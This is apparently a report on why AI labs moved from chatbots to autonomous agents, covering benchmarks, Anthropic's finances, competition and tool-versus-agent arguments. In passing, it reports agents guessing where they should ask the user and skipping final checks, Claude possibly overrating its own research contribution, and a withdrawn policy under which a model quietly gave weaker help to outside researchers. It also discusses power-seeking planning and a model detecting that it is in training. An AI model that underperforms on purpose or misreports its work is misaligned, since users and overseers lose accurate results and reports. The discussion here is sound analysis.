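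Anthropic added agent teams to Claude Code on 5 February 2026 (ChatAI, *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 4.6 With ‘Agent Teams’ and Expanded Context Window*, 2026). The feature was a research preview that let several copies of Claude Code run together and coordinate, according to heise online's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 4.6 with Agent Teams*. Agents in a team divide a single job, so one agent's output becomes another's starting point.

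*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, assigned 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The agents worked on the same files without active human intervention. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 in computing charges, they had produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers, for three kinds of processor.

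That is a large piece of software for the price, but writing a compiler suits unattended agents unusually well because the specification is precise and many existing programs can serve as tests.

By November 2026, Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2 as a "lead agent" that starts subagents, gives each one part of a job, and directs their work. In the company's tests, it coordinated hundreds of subagents, and sometimes more than a thousand. With that many agents, it is impractical for a user to approve each step. If each of a thousand agents asked one question an hour, the user would get a question every 3.6 seconds on average. The user has to approve the job as a whole, rely on automatic checks, or let one agent supervise the others.

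Anthropic provides the most detailed evidence for teams of agents, in dated notes and long technical accounts. All three leading labs moved in the same broad direction, since each sold coding agents that could work on several tasks at once.

### How well the agents work

Most of the labs' early figures for computer use come from OSWorld, a test in which an agent operates a real desktop with ordinary programs such as an office suite, an email client and a web browser. A typical task, from OpenAI's demonstration, was to download the remaining lecture slides for a programming course into a folder that was already open. The agent passes or fails each task based on the result. The median task takes a person about two minutes.

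Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% in October 2024, or 22.0% when allowed more steps. The next-best system scored under 8%. Three months later, Operator's model reached 38.1%. Anthropic put human performance at 70–75%, and OpenAI used 72.4%.

Agents have since passed the human figure on short desktop tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results for a corrected version of the test, shows Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026, working only through the screen. The best score was 90.2% on the full board, which also includes systems with other ways of reading or controlling the computer. The human figure comes from the original version of the test, so the comparison is approximate.

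Longer tasks produced much lower scores. XLANG Lab and its collaborators built *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) because they thought the original test made agents look more useful than they were. It contains 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One of them is an expense claim, like the taxi receipt but far messier. The agent has to follow instructions in a PDF, use an old reimbursement website, and find the right amount among unclear receipts. It then has to trace the order through email and bank records. A new email arrives partway through and changes the task, and at one point the records conflict in a way that only the user can resolve. (A program with a fixed set of facts plays the user.)

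In June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks in full, though it had scored 83.5% on the short tasks. The researchers found that it could usually handle individual clicks and commands. Agents failed because they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped checks at the end. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. These weaknesses were a problem for products that relied less and less on user supervision.

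Scores have risen quickly since then, but the scoring method now matters almost as much as the model. Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* average about 27 checkpoints. A strict score counts only tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, while a partial score gives credit for each one it passes. Opus 4.8's partial score was 54.8%, more than twice its strict score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses the strict score for the main chart in its guide to the results, also titled *OSWorld 2.0*.

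AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026), a page on a site that collects published scores, listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% on 1 September, about double the June result. Anthropic reports 89.3% for Fable 5.2, but this is a partial-credit score on part of a newer version, OSWorld 2.1. Fable 5.1 scored 83.5% on that measure, about twice its strict score. An agent with a partial score of 89.3% would miss roughly three checkpoints in a task with 27. Those misses could be minor, such as a badly formatted date, or could undo the value of the rest of the work, such as a payment to the wrong account.

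Anthropic's comparison also shows the other leading labs close behind. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 79.5% on the same computer-use measure, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 81.5%. Gemini scored 53.9% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, ahead of Fable 5.2 at 51.4%.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on whole projects instead of computer skills. It uses 240 digital projects that professionals had already completed, mostly for clients on freelance platforms, including animation, product design, architecture and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some cost more than $10,000. An agent receives the original brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as meeting the brief at least as well. The automation rate is the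 percentage of projects that pass.

In October 2025, the best agent's automation rate was 2.5%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%. Mazeika and colleagues kept 230 of the projects private for testing, and on a set of that size, those rates would mean about 6 and about 95 acceptable projects. Much of the gain was recent. Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

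This is the stronger evidence that agents can do paid work, because the projects were real jobs and an attractive but unusable result counts as a failure. But Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required interaction with people, so the test omits parts of freelance work such as asking a client about a vague brief or responding when the client changes their mind. *OSWorld 2.0* did include tasks that required asking the user a question, and its agents sometimes failed by guessing instead.

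## Commercial pressure and the labs' other reasons for building agents

Customers would pay for agents, competitors were building them, the income could help pay for computers, and the labs wanted AI that could do AI research. Any of these could explain why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google went beyond chatbots, and probably all of them played some part. They would leave different traces, though:

- If customers drove the change, agents should bring in a large share of a lab's revenue, and people should keep buying after the novelty wears off.
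- If rivalry drove it, labs should have changed their plans when a competitor launched something, and people inside should have said so.
- If the labs needed money for computing, they should have taken on bills that they could hardly pay by selling chatbots.
- If they wanted agents for their own research, they should use them heavily in-house, and should have planned to before there was a market.

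Yudkowsky and Soares favoured the commercial explanation in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They wrote that agents make business sense because users want them and investors are excited about them.

### What customers paid for

This report uses two kinds of sales figure. *Booked revenue* is what a company earned over a past period, according to its accounts. *Run-rate revenue* is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so a company that took in $100 million last month has a run rate of $1.2 billion. When sales are growing quickly, the run rate is far higher than what the company has earned in any year so far.

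On 12 February 2026, while announcing a $30 billion investment, Anthropic put Claude Code's run-rate revenue at over $2.5 billion. It said this had more than doubled since the start of the year and that weekly users had also doubled (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's total run rate was $14 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1*, so the coding agent made up about 18% of the total nine months after its general release.

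Claude Code's share of the growth was probably larger. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reported that the total had passed $9 billion in January. It had therefore risen by about $5 billion, and Claude Code supplied at least $1.25 billion of that, or roughly a quarter. The Claude Code figure also excludes revenue from customers who build their own agents on the model.

Later figures come from the prospectus Anthropic filed before listing its shares in November 2026. Parekh's newsletter post on the filing, *AI*, gives the annual totals, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) covers the latest quarters.

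| Period | Booked revenue | Run rate at a point in the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | – |
| 2024 | $386 million | – |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $4 billion (July) |
| January–March 2026 | about $4.8 billion | $14 billion (February) |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | – |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | – |

These totals cover everything Anthropic sells, including ordinary chat, so they alone cannot show that agents caused the growth. Parekh credited Claude Code and Cowork. The Next Web credited demand for Claude's coding abilities and, more recently, for Mythos, a model that finds security flaws. Both explanations fit the dates, since revenue rose sharply in the year Claude Code became generally available, but Anthropic's models were also getting better at other tasks.

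Anthropic's prospectus contains some more direct evidence, reported in Rijo (2026), *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. Anthropic wrote that Cowork's adoption had "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point". But at companies on its enterprise plan, users who did not write code spent less than $75 a month on average. Office workers were trying agents in large numbers without yet spending much on them, and most of the proven demand was still for programming. Agent revenue will become harder to separate from chatbot revenue, because in September 2026 Anthropic began merging Cowork with its chatbot, letting customers go from a question to a long task in the same conversation.

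In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described companies suffering "sticker shock" over the cost of AI. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40% of respondents reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called corporate worry about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far." Customers still bought more, and Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the following quarter, even though price cuts and discounts reduced it by about $600 million. Growth had slowed sharply from 144% the quarter before, but few businesses of that size have ever grown by 47% in a quarter.

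Nothing as detailed exists for the other two leading labs. OpenAI has filed for a listing, but the filing is confidential and the company is now expected to go public in 2027. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports its AI sales within much larger divisions such as cloud computing. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has spoken of a "vertical wall of demand", but Friar was describing demand for all of the company's products and responding to reports that it had missed internal targets. The evidence that customer demand led the labs to build agents is therefore strong for Anthropic, mostly in coding, and much weaker elsewhere.

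### Whether rivals' launches moved the schedule

The release dates look like a race. The three labs announced their first computer-operating agents within about three months of each other, and OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules came out in the same month. In February 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out so close together that Constellation Research covered them under one headline.

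The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the labs were reacting to one another. Three months is very little time to collect demonstrations, train a model by trial and error, build a product around it and test it for safety, so Google and OpenAI had almost certainly started before Anthropic announced anything. The labs also used similar methods, and their models learned to read a screenshot and plan several steps at about the same time, so they could have launched within weeks of each other even if none was reacting to the others. OpenAI had even delayed its first agent, which suggests it was not rushing to respond to Anthropic.

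Competitors can change a lab's announcement dates more easily than its research direction, and at least one lab has openly admitted changing its timing in response to a rival. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful and cheap reasoning model, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI launched deep research less than a week later, but Altman did not say which releases had moved, and DeepSeek's model was not an agent.

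Competition can also lead a company to delay work on agents when it fears losing ground elsewhere. In December 2025, as Google's Gemini 3 drew praise and users, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI put off several projects, including agents for shopping and health, to concentrate on improving ChatGPT.

Anthropic's prospectus shows competitive pressure over a longer period. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable threat in a prospectus, so the warning may overstate how worried Anthropic's managers are. But Mowshowitz also read the filing as ruling out slowing down alone. In his reading, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, though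 it would take its other proposed steps for pacing AI development only if the whole industry did.

That fear is reasonable because customers have alternatives and can easily switch coding agents. The code stays in the customer's files, so another company's agent can work on it the next day. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, partly because users disliked some of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive.

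Rivalry probably affected when the labs released agents, how much they charged and how long they were willing to wait. The record does not show that any of the three labs started building agents because another had.

### Paying for the computers

In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent about $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, Parekh noted, it spent 48 cents, and it made an operating profit of $974 million. Revenue from customers could now cover computing costs that had earlier required investors' money.

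Nolan reported that the profit was followed by an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing capacity bought under short-term commitments, which it wrote "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multiyear contracts. The result also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, without which the quarter would have been profitable.

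Anthropic responded by signing longer contracts. When it updated its prospectus in November 2026, it had committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reported that this total excluded a further $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments. Some of the money goes to Google, a direct competitor. Parekh counted about $161 billion in five-year leases for systems built on Google's chips and about $115 billion for Google's cloud service, so Google earns money from Anthropic's agents as well as its own.

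Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion a quarter comes to $68 billion a year. If it spread the $895 billion obligation evenly over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year, which is more than its current revenue, even before paying its employees. It can meet those bills only by growing much more.

Ordering computers to meet the expected demand for agents commits a lab to selling agents. A person who asks a chatbot ten questions a day uses little computing and will pay a modest subscription. An agent that works through the night, or directs a few hundred others, can use thousands of times as much computing, and a business may pay for all of it if the work is good. If the lab went back to selling only chatbots, it would have more capacity than its customers needed. It might use some of the excess for training, but training brings in no money until there is something to sell.

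The need to pay for computing is a good explanation of why Anthropic would now find it hard to stop building agents, but a poor explanation of why it started. The company launched computer use in 2024, when it earned $386 million, and took on commitments of this size only after agents had begun to sell.

Anthropic is not short of cash either. It had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line, which would cover about a sixth of the stated commitments. The company has raised far more than it has spent, as Mowshowitz pointed out, so it could afford to give up some sales for a while. But investors put in that money because they expected the sales.

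Anthropic has limited the formal power of outside shareholders, who usually want growth and might add to the commercial pressure after a stock market listing. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must by law balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters. An independent trust, whose members have no financial stake, generally chooses a majority of the directors. If the founders decided to withdraw an agent on safety grounds, outside shareholders could not outvote them.

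Investors could still sell their shares. A falling share price makes raising money more expensive and reduces the value of the stock held by employees, who can leave for a competitor. Parekh noted that Anthropic had already warned investors to expect slower growth, perhaps much slower. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), which covered the filing, also singled out the volatility of Anthropic's largest customers as a risk. Because bills are fixed and customers can leave, managers have a strong reason to keep the product selling, regardless of the voting rules.

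### Agents for the labs' own research

The labs are also heavy users of the agents they sell. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53, and studied their use of Claude Code. It concluded that AI was "radically changing" software work. The change had gone much further by September 2026, when Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions, according to the prospectus.

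That figure measures who produced the code, but a person may have decided what to build and specified, corrected or rejected much of what Claude wrote. Research also includes choosing experiments, interpreting results and deciding what to try next.

Anthropic attempted a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published the same month. The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them in a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude then rated the work on a six-level scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to AI working without any human involvement.

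By these ratings, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, more than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, and Claude did none of it entirely alone.

The comparison with February may make progress look more abrupt than it was. If Claude was already doing nearly enough of many tasks to count as leading them, a modest improvement would have made many of them count at once. The larger weakness is that Claude graded its own contribution. It might have overrated that contribution or relied on written records that leave out what people worked out in conversation. But even if the estimate were six times too high, Claude would still be leading over 4% of the work, several times the February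 figure, so it is hard to doubt that the share rose.

If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 35% faster. Any larger gain must come from the work that people and Claude share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside attempt to measure the speedup. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access and could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's investigators found most informative. METR added that much of that evidence had several plausible readings. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers", a sign that it thinks its research methods would be valuable to rivals.

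Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its own safety rules for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. The threshold is met when AI capabilities are improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued from METR's published findings that the company had already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment and did not see the evidence removed from the published findings.

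In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met a goal set a year earlier, to build an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that the median OpenAI researcher used almost no paid agent time in February 2026 and about $600 worth a day by late August. OpenAI cautioned that research has many bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably not grow as fast as agent use, and that people still set its research priorities.

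OpenAI justifies building an automated researcher partly on safety grounds, since it could also work on keeping AI under control. Such an agent would also have clear commercial value to a lab, even if no customer ever used it. In Anthropic's video for prospective shareholders, co-founder Tom Brown explained that the company looks for "compute multipliers", discoveries that let it train an equally capable model with less computing. With a fourfold multiplier, 25 machines can do the work of 100. Brown expected Claude to eventually find such improvements by itself.

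Anthropic briefly tried to keep some of its agents' research ability to itself. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that the model would quietly give less effective help to outsiders working on frontier language models, which it estimated would affect about 0.03% of use. Researchers objected strongly, and the company withdrew the policy. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, complained that Anthropic was still letting itself use the best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. The episode shows that a lab can treat selling a coding agent and sharing a research agent as separate decisions, but the two agents are largely the same system, since the skills that let Claude repair a customer's payroll software also let it repair the code that trains the next Claude.

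### Plans older than the market

All of this evidence comes from companies that already had agents to sell. If they had always meant to build agents, commercial pressure could have affected how quickly they built them without being the reason they did so.

The early record supports that view for two of the three labs. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, became known for a 2013 system that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. In December 2016, when OpenAI was a year-old non-profit with no products to sell, it released Universe, a platform for training AI agents to use games, websites and other programs. The agents looked at the screen and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse, which is essentially what Anthropic released as "computer use" eight years later. OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines the company's goal, artificial general intelligence,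 as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Anthropic's founding purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI, is less specific and could fit a company that makes tools or one that makes agents. Its plans were clearer by 2023. According to TechCrunch, it told potential investors that year that its future models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch. Anthropic was still selling little more than a chatbot at the time. Its plan already combined the ambition to automate work with the fear of falling behind, and it is hard to say which came first.

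There are two reasons not to read too much into the early projects. First, an agent that plays Atari cannot spend anyone's money, and a lab can study agents without deciding to give them access to people's email. Second, OpenAI shelved Universe and spent the following years on language models, whose first major commercial success was a chatbot. If chatbots had kept earning enough and models had never become reliable at long tasks, the labs might not have turned their research on agents into products.

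The ambition was also always partly commercial. In its charter, OpenAI measures success by economically valuable work, and people will pay for a system that does such work. When Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, he was forecasting both research progress and sales.

Even so, the order of events suggests that the labs moved towards agents because they intended to, rather than because of commercial pressure. OpenAI and DeepMind were training agents before anyone could buy one, and long before either had large computing bills to cover. Commercial pressure better explains what happened after the launches. Anthropic widened access to Cowork much more quickly than it had to its browser agent, during the six weeks in which Claude Code's run-rate revenue more than doubled. The pressure also gives the labs a reason to remove approval steps, since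 they earn nothing from an agent while it waits for its user.

The founders of OpenAI and DeepMind had wanted to build agents from the beginning. Without competition, they might have had more time to test what they built, but they would still have been building agents. This complicates the expectation that careful developers would keep to tools. In Karnofsky's picture, conventional wisdom about safety favoured tools, and only a greedy programmer would depart from it.

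## Whether a lab could have stayed with tools and kept its lead

A lab could have stayed with tools in two ways. It could have trained its models to act but sold only their advice, through a program that shows the next click and leaves the user to make it. Or it could have chosen not to train models to act at all. Either policy would have meant giving up the revenue from agents. The second might also have made its models less capable, if models learn to reason and program better by acting. The expectation about careful leaders holds only if a lab could have followed at least one of these policies and kept its lead.

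### Why agents might beat tools

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in 2016 that agents would be worth more than tools and would also be more intelligent.

Agents would be worth more than tools because people want results, and a tool always leaves its user with work to do. Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a safe tool, gives a driver a route, but the driver wants to be at the destination and would gladly skip the driving. An investor wants the profit, and even excellent advice about which stock to buy is only a step towards it.

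Keeping a person involved also takes time. Gwern applied Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that as one step of a job speeds up, the slow steps account for more of the total time. Suppose a job takes an hour, including ten minutes for a person to approve the work. Removing the person would make the job 1.2 times as fast. If software did the other fifty minutes' work a hundred times faster, the job would take ten and a half minutes, and removing the person would make it 21 times as fast. As AI improves, human approval therefore holds work back more, even if approving takes no longer than before. The labs' move towards automatic approval fits this prediction.

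Gwern's best example was "advanced chess", in which people compete with a program's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people left most of the play to several programs and chose among their suggestions. By about 2007, the human partners were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. But chess has a fixed goal, and nobody outside the game gets hurt. A person who approves a refund or a prescription may notice that the goal itself is wrong. Gwern accepted that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expected the pressure to adopt them to remain.

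The argument about intelligence starts from the fact that some data are more informative than others. Suppose a component fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and an engineer wants to find the limit to within a degree. This would take about a thousand tests at random temperatures, but only about ten if the engineer tested the midpoint of the remaining range each time. In general, for an error of ε, the number of tests falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). A system can reduce the data it needs in this way if it chooses its own data, but not if it learns from a fixed collection.

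Acting also produces data that no existing dataset contains. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that people had never reached.

Gwern also argued that an agent's best option is at least as good as a tool's, because an agent can always choose not to act and so can do everything a tool can do and more. This is true of the best option, but training may not find it. Gwern assumed the agent would have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The comparison also leaves out harm from accidents along the way.

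The larger problem is that Gwern defined actions broadly enough to include a network's choices of which part of an image to examine and how long to keep computing. Such choices can improve a system's answers without giving it any influence over the outside world. Even AlphaGo's practice games took place inside a computer. The argument about intelligence is therefore strong against a lab that refuses to train by trial and error, but much weaker against one that trains this way and sells only advice.

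### Three reasons, held with less confidence

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asked whether developers would have strong incentives to build systems that make plans and understand how gaining power would help them. He first gave reasons they might not. Translating a document or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require such planning, specialised systems may need less of it, and the danger might deter developers. He then gave three reasons to expect these systems anyway.

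Running experiments, selling a product and pursuing a political goal all involve choosing actions for their likely effects, so a system that can't do this will be useless for much valuable work. But Carlsmith warned against assuming that AI will need an ability because people use it for the same task. He thought such claims had a poor record. Self-driving cars, for example, managed with much less understanding of their surroundings than one might have expected.

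With the techniques available, the cheapest way to build a useful system may produce an agent even if the task doesn't need one. Carlsmith compared this to a world where carpenters have an incentive to make flammable tables because flammable wood is the cheapest material, although customers would pay just as much for fireproof ones. In AI, training one general planner and adapting it to many jobs may cost less than automating each job separately. He offered this only as a possibility, and a better technique for building tools would remove the incentive to build agents.

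The argument from byproducts of sophistication is that a system meant only to predict text might develop planning, and its designers might not notice. Carlsmith thought this was more likely if planning is very useful, so this argument depends partly on the argument from usefulness.

Carlsmith gave usefulness the most weight. He wrote that it would be "a substantial source of comfort" if such systems proved not to be uniquely useful. Sales of coding agents have since removed some of that comfort, because they show that customers will pay for a system that plans its way through a bounded task. But such a task doesn't require much understanding of power, so some of the comfort remains.

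### Bounded services and large predictors

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the fullest case that the market doesn't need powerful general agents. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, pictured advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each doing a particular kind of task. If a customer wanted a spacecraft, some services would propose designs, others would test them or look for faults, and people would set the aims. If a job needed a skill that no service had, development services would build a new service.

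A collection of separate AI services could do anything a general agent could, without any one system having every skill. Drexler argued that no single job requires all of those skills, so there is little practical reason to combine them in one agent that pursues its own goals and rewrites itself. Separate services also have safety advantages, because engineers can test each one individually and have competing systems criticise one another's proposals.

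Drexler also addressed the problem of slow human approval. He argued that basic research on AI components can run quickly with little human intervention because it doesn't directly affect the world. People are needed where a service is applied, and their guidance there helps make the result useful. This works well for designing a spacecraft, where customers have opinions about the design, but less well for filing an expense claim, which they would rather not think about.

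This model allows for some agents. Drexler counted self-driving cars among the services, and the expense agent would qualify too. He was arguing against the self-improving general agent. So if he was right, a careful lab could compete by selling weakly agentic products, without building strongly agentic ones. The expectation would then still hold in a modified form, with bounded agents in place of tools. But Drexler conceded that advanced services would make dangerous agents easier to build, and that someone would probably build them "unless actively prevented". He thought that agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, would be particularly hard to deal with.

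Today's products resemble Drexler's services in that most take a task from a user and stop when it is done. But one general model translates, writes code and plans, where he had expected many specialised components. By 2023, Drexler thought that language models had made general agents easier to develop than he had expected. Using one model for everything also weakens his safety argument, because when an agent directs hundreds of subagents that are copies of the same model, they can check one another's work but may all miss the same error.

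In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak used language models to make a case for tools. A weak person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, although the forklift has no aims of its own, and he argued that a language model could add intelligence in the same way. He estimated that developers had spent about 99.9% of a model's training computation on predicting the next piece of text and the rest on turning the predictor into a useful chatbot. Prediction gets most of the computation because the data already exist, whereas a model that has to act and wait for a reward each time can't learn from trillions of examples.

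If most of a system's intelligence comes from prediction, a lab that built only predictors could stay near the front in ability but might not stay ahead commercially. In the discussion under the post, Barak did not dispute that agents are useful or that people would build them, and he did not claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits. Another participant replied that a predictor is very easy to turn into an agent and that competition pushes people to do it. The same predictor can serve many agents at once, so a lab that sold only predictors would be supplying the people who build agents.

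### Scientist AI, on paper and in practice

If the cheapest way to build capable AI produces agents, one remedy is to build it another way. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has developed this idea furthest. In the Scientist AI proposal, he and his colleagues treated agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and *affordances*, the actions available to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, may be very intelligent but have no affordances. A Scientist AI would have as much intelligence as possible, few affordances and no goals.

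It would do this by estimating probabilities. A doctor could ask which of two diseases better explains a patient's symptoms, and the system would give a probability for each. Those probabilities can also show which test would best distinguish the diseases, so Bengio and colleagues argued that scientific discovery doesn't require agents trained by reinforcement learning. This answers part of Gwern's argument about data, because a tool can identify the best temperature to test next, but the engineer still has to run the test and can't run it any faster.

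A prediction about an election might change how people vote, and a system that learned to exploit such effects could make its own forecasts come true. To prevent that, Bengio and colleagues proposed asking the system about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or its answer affects nothing. They acknowledged that a user could still turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next and reporting back what happened.

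In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, to develop the idea. It started with $40 million from donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, while Anthropic took in about that much every five hours in the third quarter of 2026.

The main result so far is theoretical. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), written by a team that Bengio led, argues mathematically that training such a system is very unlikely to produce a dangerous one if certain assumptions hold. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes the two design choices behind the argument:

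- The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the system can learn why people say things without adopting their goals and opinions.
- Training rewards the system for explaining its data well and never for what happens as a result of its answers. The researchers call this *consequence invariance*.

To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to give dishonest answers in a coordinated way across many questions. Training penalises badly calibrated answers and doesn't reward the harm, so it doesn't push the predictor towards such coordinated dishonesty. LawZero concluded that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. But an accurate forecaster could still lose customers to an agent that does the work, and the argument doesn't address that possibility. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents that use the predictor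 as a component.

LawZero proposed experiments to test its assumptions, but its published experiments are smaller and less direct. In one study, its researchers disturbed the internal activity of existing open models while they processed one sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. That bears on whether a model might detect that it is in training, but it isn't a test of a Scientist AI. By late 2026, LawZero had shown designs, proofs and small experiments, but no working system to compare with a leading lab's models.

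LawZero also assumes that agents will exist, since one of the main proposed uses for a Scientist AI is to screen their actions. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio hoped to use the same foundation later to design safe agents, and LawZero is now researching how to do so. He doesn't expect companies to hold back on their own, and in an interview with Fortune (2026) he called the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible".

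### What the labs' experience adds

Evidence since 2024 supports the claim that trial and error makes models more capable. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone had raised a language model's score on a difficult American school mathematics exam from 15.6% to 71.0%. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to train its deep research model and its coding agent Codex, and coding agents improved greatly over the next two years. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of that improvement came from reinforcement learning and how much from larger models or better data.

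These results also weaken the forklift argument. A fairly small amount of further training can determine whether a model solves a problem at all, so the share of computation spent on prediction is a poor measure of what the rest of training contributes. That share has also changed. In July 2025, xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on the same scale as prediction. Prediction still comes first, because a model with almost no prediction training will rarely produce a correct answer by chance for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

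But DeepSeek's model was only answering mathematics questions. It wrote out solutions, a program checked the answers, and nothing outside the computer changed. A lab that sold only advice could have trained a model the same way. It could also have let a model run and test code on an isolated machine during training, then sold a product that only displayed the finished code. A lab that strictly followed the Scientist AI proposal would have had to give up more, because this kind of training rewards a model for getting results.

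The advice-only lab would still have lost sales. Some of the customers who made Claude Code a large business might have paid for a programming tool that left them to run every command themselves, but others would have gone to a competitor and perhaps moved their chatbot subscriptions too. The lab would also have learned less about how agents fail in ordinary use, and that knowledge helps in training the next model. It could have used agents only in its own research, but then it would no longer have limited itself to tools.

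Policing customers would have been just as awkward. A simple agent loop is so short that customers could easily add one, and a lab that sold access to its model would have had to detect and block those who did. A lab could also have given up its restraint gradually. In the comments on *Tools want to become agents*, one reader asked how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". Anthropic's browser agent was an agent from the start, but its gradual move to automatic approval shows how a lab can loosen its limits in small steps.

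At first, the leading labs lost little by staying with tools. In 2023, hobbyists were already building agents such as AutoGPT on top of OpenAI's models, but these were too unreliable to compete with chatbots. This fit Gwern's earlier prediction that people would prefer agents unless they were considerably worse. As agents became useful, labs had more to lose by staying with tools.

By May 2025, all three leading labs had both computer-operating agents and coding agents, and none tried to keep its lead with tools alone after that. OpenAI was a partial exception in December 2025, when it postponed agents for shopping and health but kept selling others. Google DeepMind succeeded with a tool, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and leaves the laboratory work to people. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But Google was developing agents at the same time.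 LawZero chose a non-agentic system, but it was never one of the leading labs.

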